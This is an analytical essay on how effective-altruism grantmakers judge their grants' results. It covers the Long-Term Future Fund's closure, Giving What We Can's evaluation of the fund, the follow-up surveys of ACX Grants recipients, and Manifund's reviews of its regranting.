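EA Funds announced the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund on 11 August 2026 and launched the Transformative AI Fund the same day. Caleb Parikh, the outgoing head, wrote in the announcement that the new team would not inherit the name because he thought the fund's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement" and a new team should build its own.

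If he is right, a donor who was happy with the old fund should give wherever its managers go next. Some are continuing part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and at Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka recently started. They also kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining money and gave about $0.9 million to the new fund.

By Parikh's reasoning, the old fund's record is also a poor guide to its later grants. Five permanent managers left between mid-2020 and mid-2023, and the chair changed. Someone donating in 2025 was relying on a largely different group from the one whose grants Sempere reviewed, although Habryka belonged to both. To use the record as Parikh suggests, a donor would need results for each manager, which the fund doesn't seem to have published.

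Judgement was probably only part of the explanation. Bergal partly credited accepting applications at any time, which brought in projects that other funders never saw. The new fund will do the same, so that advantage may survive. But the old fund started when few others made grants in AI safety, and Parikh notes that several funders now run large programmes in the same area. Even with the same managers, a grant in 2027 might make less difference than one in 2019, because the applicant could more easily get the money elsewhere.

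One of the LTFF's main ideas was to rely mostly on part-time managers, because Parikh doubts that full-time grantmaking is a good way to develop deep knowledge of a field. The new Transformative AI Fund instead has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and is hiring a second full-time grantmaker. If Parikh is right, this team might choose somewhat worse grants. But it should be better able to check on them, since the old managers regularly gave lack of time as their reason for not doing so.

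Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* takes a similar view of the fund's track record. The charity decided in 2023 to rely on the LTFF for its recommendations, but doesn't think that conclusion applies to the new fund, which has new managers and a slightly different remit. It considers it a good sign that the old managers handed over money they could have distributed themselves. It plans to evaluate the new fund once there are grants to review, most likely in early 2027.

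EA Funds has promised to report more than the LTFF did. It plans quarterly reports with write-ups of representative grants and breakdowns by cause area, grant size and "impact assessment". The totals will include grants that are too sensitive to list by name. EA Funds also tells donors on the fund's page, *Transformative AI Fund*, that the team tracks the outcomes of applications. It asked people to judge the fund by its reports rather than by its launch post. In mid-August, the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) page listed only the announcements of the launch and the closure. EA Funds promised the first report before the end of 2026, and it does not seem to have appeared by 5 December.

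Even if it arrives on time, it can't include much about results, because someone who started a six-month stipend in October 2026 will be only halfway through it at the new year. The managers can explain what they funded and why, as in the LTFF's payout reports. They could also record how likely they think each project is to reach a stated goal. A reviewer in 2028 could then compare the results with the managers' expectations without having to reconstruct those expectations, as Sempere did.

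## Outside scrutiny of the Long-Term Future Fund by donors and evaluators

EA Funds kept a public database of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, so donors could examine them without waiting for the fund to review itself. In November 2023, Giving What We Can evaluated the fund as a whole and recommended it to donors. In June 2024, a reader of the EA Forum searched the database for projects that had come to nothing and wrote about one of them. Both could be right, because the reader looked at what a grant had produced, while Giving What We Can mostly looked at how the managers chose grants.

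### A video game that never appeared

In July 2022 the fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem. The problem is that an AI pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Almost two years later, *Review of Past Grants* (Nicolae, 2024) found no mention of the game online except in EA Funds' own database. The company had released one game, a city-building simulator called NewCity, in 2020. It stopped developing NewCity in 2023 and made the source code public.

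Nicolae relied on publicly available information, as Sempere had in 2021, but the method works much better here because a company marketing a game wants people to find it.

The fund manager who had evaluated the grant replied that the developer didn't seem to have done much with the money. In retrospect, the manager considered it a bad grant, though something might still come of it. The manager called such projects extremely high-variance and said that most early-stage software ventures produce nothing. At market salaries, $100,000 would pay for only two to five months of engineering. The fund had made the grant when money was unusually plentiful, partly because of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and good projects were hard to find. The manager probably wouldn't make the same grant again.

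Having plenty of money is only a partial defence of the grant. A funder in that position can reasonably back weaker projects, but it can also save some of the money for later. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund could have given the same $100,000 to a stronger applicant. Its managers could hardly have foreseen the collapse, but another manager, who had not investigated the grant, guessed that it fell short even of the fund's 2022 standard.

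Readers also asked what conditions the fund had set. EA Funds staff answered that all grantees sign an agreement and send progress reports every six months. The fund had not paid this grant in stages. For a similar project, it would now try to tie payments to concrete results, although agreeing on those results could double the time needed to evaluate an application. Staff believed the developer had put in the promised hours, and they were nervous about reclaiming money for poor progress when nobody had defined good progress in advance.

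The fund already had progress reports written by its grantees. These were self-evaluations, but a retrospective could have started with them.

Even a finished game might have been hard to rate. Nicolae doubted that it would have added much to Robert Miles's two 2017 videos on the same problem. The fund's managers disagreed about the value of the closest precedent, *Universal Paperclips*. This browser game about an AI that makes paperclips had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One manager knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it and thought educational games on such subjects were probably doomed. The manager behind the Lone Pine grant knew several people who had come across safety ideas through the game and suggested that a survey of people in the field might find a few more. They guessed that the game had been worth more than $100,000.

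### How much one bad grant can prove

Nicolae pointed out that $100,000 could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives or paid for about 4,000 cataract operations. A commenter objected that the fund had promised its donors it would work on the long-term future, so it could not have spent their money on malaria. That is a fair defence of the managers, but a donor who is still deciding where to give can choose either cause.

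For such a donor, the comparison depends on how likely the game was to help prevent a catastrophe. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by three in a billion would save about 25 lives in expectation, without counting future generations. No reviewer could detect an effect that small. One critic added that the game might even have done harm, because people who heard that a movement devoted to doing good was paying for video games might stop taking its warnings about AI seriously. A reviewer therefore has to look for something easier to observe, such as players who later went to work in the field.

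The missing game is weak evidence about the fund as a whole. Its grant was one of more than 820 and accounted for about 0.3% of the money. Nicolae could probably have found an equally striking example whether a tenth of the grants had failed (about 80) or two thirds (nearly 550).

Nicolae also claimed to have found "numerous other cases, many even worse". They included digital creators who had made very little, people who needed large sums to change careers, and independent researchers with no published papers. The researchers are the least convincing group, since Sempere had found that some grantees with nothing online had done unpublished work. Even so, donors would have learned much more from a count of all these cases and the number of grants checked than from the video game, but Nicolae gave neither figure. Nicolae wrote about Lone Pine because it was a company rather than a private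 individual. EA Funds staff asked for the list to compare it with the grantees' progress reports.

Several of the fund's defenders said it was unfair to single out a failure afterwards, because outreach projects nearly always fail and a few large successes make up for the rest. This argument had a similar gap, since they could have said the same if every grant had failed. A commenter sympathetic to hits-based giving thought that one huge success in every five or ten grants might be plenty, but asked whether the fund was getting such successes. The same commenter wanted funders to label their long shots in advance, so that neither critics nor defenders could choose the examples later.

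Another commenter argued that nobody can predict whether a game will become popular, but there should be little doubt that it will get made, so a series of missing products would suggest poor vetting. The manager behind the grant had seen many software projects fail to produce anything and thought this was normal. A count of how many grantees delivered what they were paid to make would have tested this. EA Funds staff did say, without giving numbers, that "speculative advocacy" grants had rarely worked out, judging by the progress reports, but that the fund had made few of them.

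### Paying someone else to check

One participant in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism found that EA Funds had received roughly $50 million across all its funds and made hundreds of grants, but had never published an assessment of the results. Two other grant programmes in the movement hadn't either. Someone pointed out Sempere's review, which the participant had not known about, but an outsider wrote it, so the finding about EA Funds' own publications still stood.

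Readers suggested some remedies that would take little effort. EA Funds could automatically send grantees a form showing what they had written in their applications and asking how much of it they had achieved. A person would check a random sample of the answers to encourage honesty. The participant who had reported the missing assessments didn't much trust self-assessment and preferred an outside check, even one that only recorded whether there was evidence that each project had taken place. Such a check would not measure impact, but it would have identified the Lone Pine grant.

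Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the 2021 review to Sempere, thought 2 to 8% of the fund's budget would be reasonable to spend on evaluation, but warned that funders might not like it. Another commenter proposed setting aside 2% of grant money for an external evaluator. If the fund gave away $1 million a year, this would come to $60,000 over three years, which the commenter thought would pay a very competent person for four to six months.

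The fund was several times larger than that. It paid out $5.36 million in the eleven months to March 2024, 2% of which is about $107,000. At the commenter's rate, that would pay for seven to eleven months of work, or at least a full day for each of the 141 grants. In a day, an evaluator could read the application and progress reports, look at what the grantee had made and interview them. The evaluation would cost as much as two or three average grants, so it would be worthwhile if it helped the managers avoid a few grants like Lone Pine.

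The managers usually say they don't have time to write reviews. That is a good reason not to do it themselves, but a weaker reason not to hire someone else, since hiring takes mostly money. EA Funds staff said they had commissioned some evaluation work, were unhappy with the results and were looking for a better approach. They didn't publish the work, so donors can't tell whether it was poor or its findings were unwelcome.

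### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Giving What We Can examined the fund because it recommends charities and funds to donors and wanted to know whose judgement it could rely on. In an online question-and-answer session, *AMA* (Hoeijmakers, Alana HF and Townsend, 2023), the charity's researchers said their donors had been giving more to the LTFF than to the other funds they might have examined in the same area.

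According to Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the researchers asked each organisation for information and then picked out the questions whose answers would decide whether to rely on that organisation. They showed the organisation these questions, sometimes changed them in response, and investigated until they could justify a decision. They spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. If they had spent all of that time on the 263 grants that the LTFF made in the year to March 2023, they would have had about 18 minutes for each grant.

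The charity recommended the LTFF as a "top-rated" fund and decided to give it half the budget of its own new fund for reducing global catastrophic risks. It thought the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. The LTFF could also put a lot more money to use, and the researchers knew of no clearly better option for donors.

The evaluators found two main faults. The fund's managers needed to record more of their reasoning about grants, and to make it better and more varied. They also took too long to answer applicants. Giving What We Can attributes both problems mainly to a sharp rise in applications that the fund had struggled to keep up with. EA Funds later said in a comment on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* that it evaluated grants more slowly than it would like, but broadly faster than comparable funds.

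Thin internal records would also hamper any later retrospective, since the fund no longer required the detailed write-ups that Sempere had relied on.

### Good procedure and good results

None of the charity's reasons for recommending the LTFF was about what past grants had achieved, so its review was a process evaluation rather than an outcome evaluation. For the Lone Pine grant, a process evaluator would ask whether the manager had looked at the developer's earlier work, considered what could go wrong and written down what the money should produce. The manager could have done all of this without a game being made. Nicolae found out that there was no game, but not whether the grant had been a reasonable bet.

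A fund's procedures are only loosely linked to its results, as the charity's comparison of the LTFF with another fund illustrates. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) assessed the Emerging Challenges Fund, which the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy runs for donors concerned with similar risks, and listed how it differed from the LTFF.

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |
|---|---|---|
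| Typical recipients | Individuals and small or new projects | Larger organisations |
| Grants | Many and small, with less time for each | Fewer and larger, with more time for each |
| If the fund did not pay | The project would more often go unfunded | Another funder would more often pay |
| Public explanations | Less information, but more even-handed | More information, but little on possible downsides |
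| Room to improve procedures | More | Less |

Although the Emerging Challenges Fund had better procedures, Townsend did not conclude that its grants were more cost-effective. The charity could not justify preferring either fund for a donor's next dollar, so it split its money equally between them. The researchers could tell little about either fund's results, so the equal split doesn't mean they had measured both and found a tie.

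The same report checks the outcome of only one grant. Longview had made the grant several years earlier and forecast how the recipient would do on some key measures. Townsend compared the forecasts with public information and found that the recipient had matched or exceeded them. The check was possible because Longview had written its forecasts down. Longview now checks its forecasts only when it renews a grant, so it misses the outcomes of grants it doesn't renew, much as the LTFF missed those of grantees who never reapplied.

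Townsend thought results were particularly hard to judge in this field because experts often disagree about whether a grant did good or harm, much of the work is new, and there are no widely accepted measures of success. In its report on the LTFF, the charity also acknowledged that its researchers had conflicts of interest, little expertise in the subject and limited access to information, partly because the fund had not been set up for this kind of evaluation.

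### What donors took the recommendation to mean

The charity's "top-rated" label was relative to the other options it had examined, not a score on an absolute scale. Hoeijmakers and colleagues explained that they might recommend an evaluator whose work had not particularly impressed them if donors with a plausible set of values had no better choice. In this area they had examined just two funds, and had not yet looked at a third, run by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge.

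At least one donor understood the recommendation differently. They had assumed, partly from the charity's publicity, that the LTFF's work was comparable to that of GiveWell, which publishes detailed estimates of how much good each dollar given to a health charity does. Nicolae thought many donors to the fund expected the same. The LTFF's managers denied meaning to give this impression, and one told anybody who wanted that kind of rigour not to give to the fund. Another pointed out that GiveWell's average grant was over $5 million and the LTFF's about $40,000, so the LTFF could not put nearly as much work into each grant.

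Townsend, who had left the charity by then, told the donor that the charity tries to find the options with the highest expected impact given a donor's values, and that these may not be the most thoroughly checked. Someone who thinks AI could cause a global catastrophe might still prefer the LTFF to a well-studied health charity. That is reasonable, but such a donor would want to know how thoroughly the fund had been checked. One reader suggested putting a small label on the riskier recommendations, with a link to an explanation. Townsend worried that warnings could make people too negative about these funds.

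### No second evaluation

Giving What We Can seems never to have evaluated the LTFF again. *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* covers a global health fund run by Founders Pledge and the Movement Grants programme of Animal Charity Evaluators. The researchers had decided against recommending Movement Grants in 2023 but recommended it in 2024, largely because they thought it had improved. This change within a year suggests that the LTFF's rating could also have changed, in either direction. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* lists the LTFF among the next priorities for re-evaluation, but the fund closed before that happened.

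Giving What We Can doesn't yet recommend the Transformative AI Fund, but it accepts donations for it because it considers the problem pressing and thinks donors in this field generally do best to give through specialised grantmakers. When its researchers evaluate the new fund, they will still have little to examine beyond how the managers choose grants.

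## ACX Grants: asking every grantee after one year and after three

Scott Alexander has asked every ACX grantee what came of the money and published the answers, as critics of the Long-Term Future Fund wanted that fund to do. His first survey, in late 2022, covered 40 projects, including 38 he had announced the previous December and two that outside donors had paid for. In June 2025 he surveyed the same 40 grantees again, along with the 33 from the second round, whose grants were then 16 months old.

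In the 2025 survey on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander put the grantees' words in block quotes and kept his comments outside them, so readers can tell who is making each claim. In 2022 he only summarised what the grantees had written, but he published their scores, which he did not do in 2025.

### The self-ratings of 2022

The 2022 Astral Codex Ten post has scores for 33 of the 40 projects, on the scale where 5 meant "about as well as expected".

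| Score | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | A deworming drug |
| 9 | 2 | Manifold, the forecasting site |
| 8 | 8 | An AI safety researcher's search for a professorship |
| 7 | 5 | Mobile slaughterhouses in Uganda |
| 6 | 6 | Economic advice to the Rwandan government |
| 5 | 4 | An undergraduate thesis on neutrinos |
| 4 | 4 | A forecasting wiki |
| 1 | 1 | A brain study that had not begun |
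| No score | 7 | Lobbying in Australia |

Twenty-four of the 33 (73%) rated themselves above 5, and five below it. The published scores average 6.7. Alexander's average of 6.5 includes some private projects.

If grantees had predicted accurately and scored honestly, the average should have been close to 5. Alexander offered three explanations for the higher average: grantees had been too pessimistic when they applied, they were now exaggerating to look good, or things had really gone better than expected. Pessimism would be odd in people applying for money, though applicants may privately expect less than they promise. A rough check for exaggeration is to look at the 14 grantees who used their updates to ask readers for money, staff or other help, since they had the most reason to look successful. They averaged 6.9, and the other 19 averaged 6.5. With so few grantees, that gap could easily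 be chance, and the comparison would not detect exaggeration common to everyone.

Soon after the first awards, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX began giving away large sums through its Future Fund, and several ACX grantees got much bigger grants from it. Alexander thought this might be the most important result of his programme, since it involved more money than he had given out. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and his 2025 list of the programme's achievements does not include the Future Fund grants.

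The scores also look strange for a programme that backs long shots, since most of its projects should fall short of the average result. Grantees who rated themselves 7 or 8 were probably judging whether their work was on schedule, which was all most of them could judge after a year. Alexander said that few had anything decisive to report.

The 2025 updates offer a check on the scores. None of the five grantees who had rated themselves below 5 had a clear success to show three years later:

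- The forecasting wiki was barely active.
- The brain researcher had returned the money.
- A Utah carbon-tax campaign had missed its signature target.
- Alexander could not find the start-up that was supposed to come out of a drug-screening project.
- The team behind a platform for matching scientists described the service but gave no results.

High scores were less informative. Of the five projects that grantees rated 9 or 10, the deworming drug had reached mid-stage trials in patients and Manifold had become one of Alexander's favourite successes. Two others had changed direction, and the leaders of a Stanford biosecurity centre said it had gone well but kept the details private. A low rating is probably easier to believe, because a grantee gains nothing by inventing one.

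### A quarter without an update

In 2025, 18 of the 73 entries (25%) had no update from the grantee. Alexander states this in 17 of them, and for the other, a company called Valuebase, he explains that "wires got crossed". Grantees were less likely to send updates as time passed. All 40 first-round grantees had sent one in 2022, but 14 of them sent none in 2025. In the newer round, only 4 of 33 sent none.

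Alexander looked for public traces of most of the silent grantees.

| What he found | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Grantee clearly active | 7 | Valuebase, a stroke laboratory at Duke University |
| Project closed or nearly idle | 3 | A science journal, an open-source vaccine group |
| The parent organisation, but nothing about the project | 1 | A model of food supplies after a disaster |
| Nothing newer than an earlier update, or nothing at all | 7 | A guide to achieving political change |

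Valuebase, which makes software for estimating land values, is probably the most valuable company to have come out of ACX Grants, but a reviewer who counted grantees that didn't reply as failures would have included it. A reader soon explained in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that the researcher behind the food model had left the organisation, and that the project had led to a peer-reviewed paper. Luca de Leo, another grantee who hadn't replied, wrote that he didn't think he had ever received the request.

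The seven grantees whom Alexander couldn't trace had received only about $128,000 between them, or 4% of the money, according to the award announcements on Astral Codex Ten. Four of them had grants of $5,000 or less. A larger sum, $310,000, had gone to four grantees who did answer but asked Alexander not to publish details.

### The AI safety grants

About $291,000 of the programme's $3 million went to AI safety. That total includes all of a $90,000 grant for Australian lobbying that also covered biosecurity. Alexander had passed the first round's AI applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, and he mostly wanted to avoid AI in the second round.

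Scott Alexander considers the Australian grant's outcome one of the programme's best results. In 2021 he paid for a year of the time of Nathan Ashby, a political operative who commented on the blog, and admitted that he had "no idea what to do with him right now". Ashby and two colleagues founded a policy institute, which later changed its leadership and was renamed Good Ancestors. It received another $65,000 in the second round.

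In the update Alexander quotes, Good Ancestors reports giving evidence on AI safety to an Australian Senate inquiry, alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook. It was the only non-profit to do so in person. Alexander goes further, crediting the group with getting the government to sign an international declaration on AI safety and to work with organisations concerned with existential risk. He thought its achievements alone went a substantial way towards justifying the cost of all ACX Grants.

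The larger claims are therefore the funder's, and he doesn't explain how he knows the lobbying was decisive. Other governments presumably signed the same declaration without an ACX grantee to persuade them. Elsewhere in the post, he estimates more modestly that his grantees moved the Australian government's attention to AI risk from the 50th to the 60th percentile of possible outcomes. How much that matters depends on whether Australia can influence AI that companies mostly build elsewhere. Alexander thinks it can, because middle-sized countries help set international standards and companies usually obey the rules of any significant market. He gave the group another $65,000 in October 2025, as he reported on Astral Codex Ten.

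The smallest AI grant was $5,000 to help an anonymous doctoral student interview for professorships. He got a post and now leads AI safety research at what Alexander calls a good university. He was already at a top university, and the schools that interviewed him paid some of his expenses, so he might well have succeeded without the grant. But such a small grant could be worthwhile even if it helped only a little. If it raised his chance of getting a post by five percentage points, that works out to $100,000 per additional professor.

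Luca de Leo, whose grant came from an outside donor, made the strongest claim of any grantee about what would have happened without the grant. In 2022 he said he was 90% sure that filling in the ACX form was the most pivotal thing he would ever do. He was then an intern at an incubator for AI charities, and by 2025 he was running the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. His statement is direct evidence of counterfactual impact, but he made it to his funder within a year of the grant, while asking for help with a visa.

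For the other three AI grants, totalling $131,000, Alexander could report that the recipients were active but not what his money had added. The Tarbell Fellowship, which trains early-career journalists, had finished its first class of seven, but he could not find the programme he had funded. Apart Research, which helps people start in AI safety research, sent no update, so he linked to its own impact figures. The organisers of a workshop received $40,000 for research that participants would do afterwards, because the workshop already had funding. In 2025 Alexander reported only that the workshop had taken place.

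### When the project fails and the person does well

Some of the programme's AI safety results came from grants made for other purposes. Michael Sklar received $100,000 to write software that would help regulators check the designs of drug trials. His team made its method about ten million times more efficient and showed it to American and European regulators. Then OpenAI released GPT-4, and the team switched to AI safety. Sklar and a colleague later worked at Anthropic, researching how language models work internally. Another grantee, known only as S, received $10,000 towards a political career, lost an election and now works at an AI policy think tank.

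Alexander almost always approves of a move into AI safety, but he wondered how Sklar's original project might have turned out. Counting every change of plan as a failure would encourage grantees to finish work they no longer believed in. Sempere avoided this by accepting a different result if it was similarly valuable.

Under that rule, a grant to an able person can hardly fail. Most able people will do something worthwhile within three years, and a generous reviewer could credit it to the original funder. Tracing how the grant led to the later work helps to avoid this. Jimmy Koppel received $40,000 for tutoring software. Large language models overtook his original idea, but he reused parts of the code in another tutor, and that work led to a company that helps programmers learn unfamiliar code. Sklar's grant helped to build the team that later changed fields. Nobody has published such a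 link for S. If S joined the think tank because of losing the election, a grant that helped S win would have prevented the good result.

Rating the project and the person separately would be clearer. S's project failed but S did well, and a donor can decide which to care about. One commenter suggested following up with rejected applicants for comparison. This should be feasible, since about 500 of the first round's 656 applicants had agreed to let Alexander publish their applications.

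Projects can also succeed at something their funder didn't intend. Alexander gave $10,000 to a Seattle campaign for approval voting, which would let people vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council responded by putting a rival system on the ballot, in which voters rank the candidates, and the rival narrowly won. In the entry for this grant, Alexander asks whether that counts as a success and doesn't decide, but near the end of the same post he lists the new voting system among his grantees' accomplishments.

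### What an investor would have earned

To judge whether the programme had been worth $3 million, Alexander imagined that he had been a venture capitalist buying small stakes in very new companies. He reasoned as follows:

1. Start-ups that came out of ACX Grants are worth about $50 million.
2. Investors at such an early stage usually get about 5%, which would now be worth $2.5 million.
3. About a fifth of the grants went to would-be start-ups. If the charitable four fifths did equally well, they are "worth" four times as much, or $10 million.

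The total is $12.5 million, about four times the cost. Alexander called this estimate a sanity check and warned against treating it as a real number. The method in effect values the whole programme at a quarter of what its start-ups are worth (5% times five), so the programme breaks even if they are worth $12 million.

The $50 million is Alexander's total for three companies. Investors had valued Manifold at $22 million and Highway Pharmaceuticals, which is developing a drug for cats, at $5 million. Valuebase had raised $14 million, and Alexander put its value in the "mid 9 digits" in a footnote. That would be around $500 million, ten times his total, so he probably meant eight digits. Highway's founder, Trevor Klee, commented that Valuebase was probably worth three to five times what it had raised, or $42 million to $70 million. That would make the total $69 million to $97 million. Alexander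 chose a lower figure because the valuations were old and Manifold had struggled to find revenue.

The 5% stake is a generous assumption. Manifold and Highway each received $20,000, which would buy 5% of a company valued at $400,000 but only 1% of one valued at $2 million. A real investor's share would also have shrunk as later investors bought in.

| Assumption | Start-ups | Notional stake | Charitable part | Total |
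|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's estimate | $50m | $2.5m | $10m | $12.5m |
| Without Valuebase | $27m | $1.35m | $5.4m | $6.75m |
| Without Valuebase or Manifold | $5m | $0.25m | $1m | $1.25m |
| Alexander's estimate with a 1% stake | $50m | $0.5m | $2m | $2.5m |

Alexander acknowledged that much of the value came from one outlier. His estimate holds up if either one of the two large companies is excluded, but if both are excluded it falls well below the $3 million he spent. The two companies received $75,000, or 2.5% of the money.

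The last step is the weakest. To judge whether the charitable grants were worth their cost, Alexander assumed that they had done as well as the start-ups, but investors' opinion of a forecasting website is not evidence about a deworming drug. He did point out that the assumption could also underrate the charitable grants, since he had chosen projects for the good they might do, and any market value was a side effect.

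A share price also doesn't show what would have happened without the grant. One of Manifold's founders commented that they would never have built the site without Alexander or the grant competition. According to the founder, entering the competition was their first project together, and they had a working version on the day Alexander told them they had won. His announcement brought them hundreds of users. The competition and the publicity seem to have mattered more than the $20,000. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, Alexander says several grantees found recognition more helpful than cash. A donor without a popular blog shouldn't expect the same return from the same grants.

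Alexander never owned any of the notional 5%. For the 2025 round he planned to replace some grants with contracts that would give the programme a claim to shares if a start-up succeeded. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that it seemed foolish not to collect some of this money for future rounds.

### What Alexander learned

The lobbying and advocacy groups impressed Alexander most. Besides Good Ancestors, he named a campaign to give kidney donors a tax credit, a think tank on science funding and a group promoting land taxes. But he warned that lobbyists may be better than scientists at sounding successful, and that politicians may make people feel heard without changing policy. Some other grantmakers had told him that a lobbying group they had funded looked excellent but might be doing harm by taking attention from better ones.

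His list of successes also omits the advocates who did badly, including the Utah carbon-tax campaign and an effort to repeal a law on runaway teenagers. He found no trace of the repeal effort. The kidney campaign had got a bill before Congress. Prediction markets gave the bill a 45% chance of passing in June 2025, and by October they gave it a 25% chance of passing that year. Researchers with science grants could often point to a published paper, but Alexander couldn't tell whether it had changed anything.

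Alexander was disappointed that people with conventional credentials usually did better than small, scrappy ventures. His main example was Innovate Animal Ag, whose founder had been to Yale and worked at Google. The group helped bring American egg farms a technology that spares them from killing male chicks. It already had money from Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, so Alexander wondered how much difference he had made. The founder replied that about 90% of the usual animal welfare donors wouldn't support a group that works with the farming industry, and that raising the money elsewhere might have been possible but would have taken much longer.

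A commenter thought this lesson came partly from how Alexander chose grantees. Alexander can probably recognise a good applicant more easily when the credentials are familiar, so more of his unconventional choices would be mistakes even if both groups were equally able. In that case, he has learned more about his own judgement than about the applicants.

Alexander also came to value speed. He once asked two or three teams about something he needed, and the Manifold team built it before some of the others replied. Fast workers may be better, but a survey after one to three years will favour them even if they aren't. Drug developers, for example, can't hurry through several phases of clinical trials. A team trying to replicate a study on brain rhythms and learning was still assembling its equipment in June 2025, and announced its results a year later, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast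 (2026). Another commenter warned that applicants will start replying promptly once they know a funder is watching for it.

Alexander's last lesson was that when he liked an idea but couldn't see how it would pay off, his doubt almost always proved correct, although he couldn't rule out benefits that were hard to measure. He had written some of his doubts down in 2021, so the evidence for this doesn't rest entirely on memory, which can favor doubts about projects that failed. He was "on the fence" about the land-valuation project that became Valuebase, because counties might ignore the software even if it worked perfectly. Investors have disagreed with him about its prospects, but he may still be right that better valuations won't change how counties tax land.

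Manifold is the exception to the lesson about credentials and the best example of the lesson about speed. Its co-founder James Grugett helped pay for the second round of ACX Grants, another co-founder, Austin Chen, helped evaluate applications in the third, and Manifund handles the administration. Alexander lists Manifund among Manifold's achievements, so one of his biggest successes now helps him run the programme. He knows this team far better than he knows most grantees. He had missed, for example, that a psychology project he funded had been running for years.

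In 2024 Scott Alexander gave $34,000 to Spartacus, a website where people promise to act if enough others do, even though a similar site existed. He had learned from Manifold that backing several attempts at the same problem was like buying several lottery tickets, but he hoped he wasn't "over-updating on one dramatic event". A year later, Spartacus had run a few small campaigns and was still looking for a market.

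## Manifund's reviews of its regranting programme in 2025 and 2026

Manifund has published two general reviews of its regranting, and both were also appeals for money. Richardson's 2025 review opened by inviting donors to fund that year's regrantors, and the 2026 list of successes is part of a fundraising post. That post asks donors to contribute 5% towards Manifund's running costs, which would come to about $100,000 if it raised its minimum of $2 million, or $250,000 if it reached its target of $5 million. Manifund therefore had a reason to present the programme well. Even so, the 2025 review criticises three grants by name, whereas Sempere published no negative ratings.

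### Three good fits and three poor ones

Jesse Richardson had recently joined Manifund from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and called the review his "low-confidence, hot takes". He was looking for early-stage projects that needed money quickly, that Open Philanthropy might miss, and that a regrantor was unusually well placed to judge. Manifund had similarly told its regrantors that year that good regrants are often "local, small & fast". A grant is local if the regrantor found the project through their own network. An organisation that has already raised $1 million doesn't count as small.

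Richardson's first favourite was the $143,200 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to the team that became Timaeus. The team wanted to find out whether developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training, was a promising approach to AI safety. Most of the money came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had mentored the team's leader, Jesse Hoogland, and so knew more about the team than most donors could. Hoogland told Manifund that the money let them start months earlier and helped persuade later funders. Richardson thought they would probably have got that funding anyway.

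ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology and policy, received $37,000 from two regrantors. At the time, two people ran it part-time on $35,000 a year. One of the regrantors, Joel Becker, explained that philanthropists avoided the subject because they lacked expertise or feared the politics. By the time of the review, ChinaTalk's audience had grown from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers. Richardson was particularly impressed that it had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most people in the West had noticed it.

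The third favourite was $9,000 towards Gavin Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research. Two regrantors quickly paid for the cheapest version, and then Open Philanthropy and other donors added $17,000. Richardson admitted that the survey got about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong as the previous year's, and that Leech had not made a planned edition for policymakers, but said he would have endorsed the grant even if he had known the result in advance. Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, thought less of the grant than Richardson did.

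The largest of the three poor fits was a $250,000 grant from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, to a publication the centre was about to launch, now called *AI Frontiers*. The proposal, Manifund's *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, lists Hendrycks and two of the centre's other leaders as the team, and he became the publication's editor-in-chief. Richardson liked the first articles and thought the grant was a reasonable use of money. But regranting is meant for donors who want Hendrycks to find good work elsewhere, and those who admire his own projects can give to his centre directly.

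Leopold Aschenbrenner, who founded the investment firm Situational Awareness, gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The money was for the pilot of a new benchmark, a standard test of what AI models can do. Richardson disliked the secrecy of the proposal and the size of the grant. He also worried that a good benchmark might help companies train more capable models, and he pointed out that Epoch already had major funders. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists grants of $6.9 million in April 2023 and $4.1 million in April 2024, each more than 20 times the size of the regrant.

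The last of the three grants was $100,000 from Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, to SaferAI, a French group that studies how companies manage AI risks. Richardson thought SaferAI might be growing too fast for its relatively inexperienced leaders, though he didn't know the team and was relying on what Gleave and SaferAI had written. He praised SaferAI's frank account of how its plans could fail, but applicants who see a reviewer quote such an account against them may write more cautiously next time.

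### What the verdicts were about

Readers can learn little from Richardson's verdicts about which grants worked, because the Epoch and SaferAI grants were only a few months old and *AI Frontiers* had been running for two weeks. Richardson said that if *AI Frontiers* turned out to have a large impact, he might decide that how it got its money mattered less. Austin Chen, who edited the review, added that he wasn't calling any of the three a bad grant, and that some of the recipients deserved far more money. He argued that the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy or an ordinary donor could support such organisations just as easily.

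Fit is related to counterfactual impact. An organisation with several funders can probably replace a regrantor's $100,000, while a new team with none may have to wait or give up. But anyone could have predicted this on the day of the grant, and a reviewer has to look at what happened afterwards to find out whether the prediction was right.

Manifund published replies from two regrantors. Hendrycks objected to the inclusion of *AI Frontiers* because it was so new. He suggested that Manifund instead use his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark, which had similar features but was old enough to judge on its merits. Gleave defended SaferAI, saying that it was one of very few policy organisations to have gained any influence in the European Union, and that it couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, which also ruled out many other sources. This is a good answer to the objection that SaferAI already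 had funders, because the number of funders is only a rough guide to how easily it could have replaced the $100,000.

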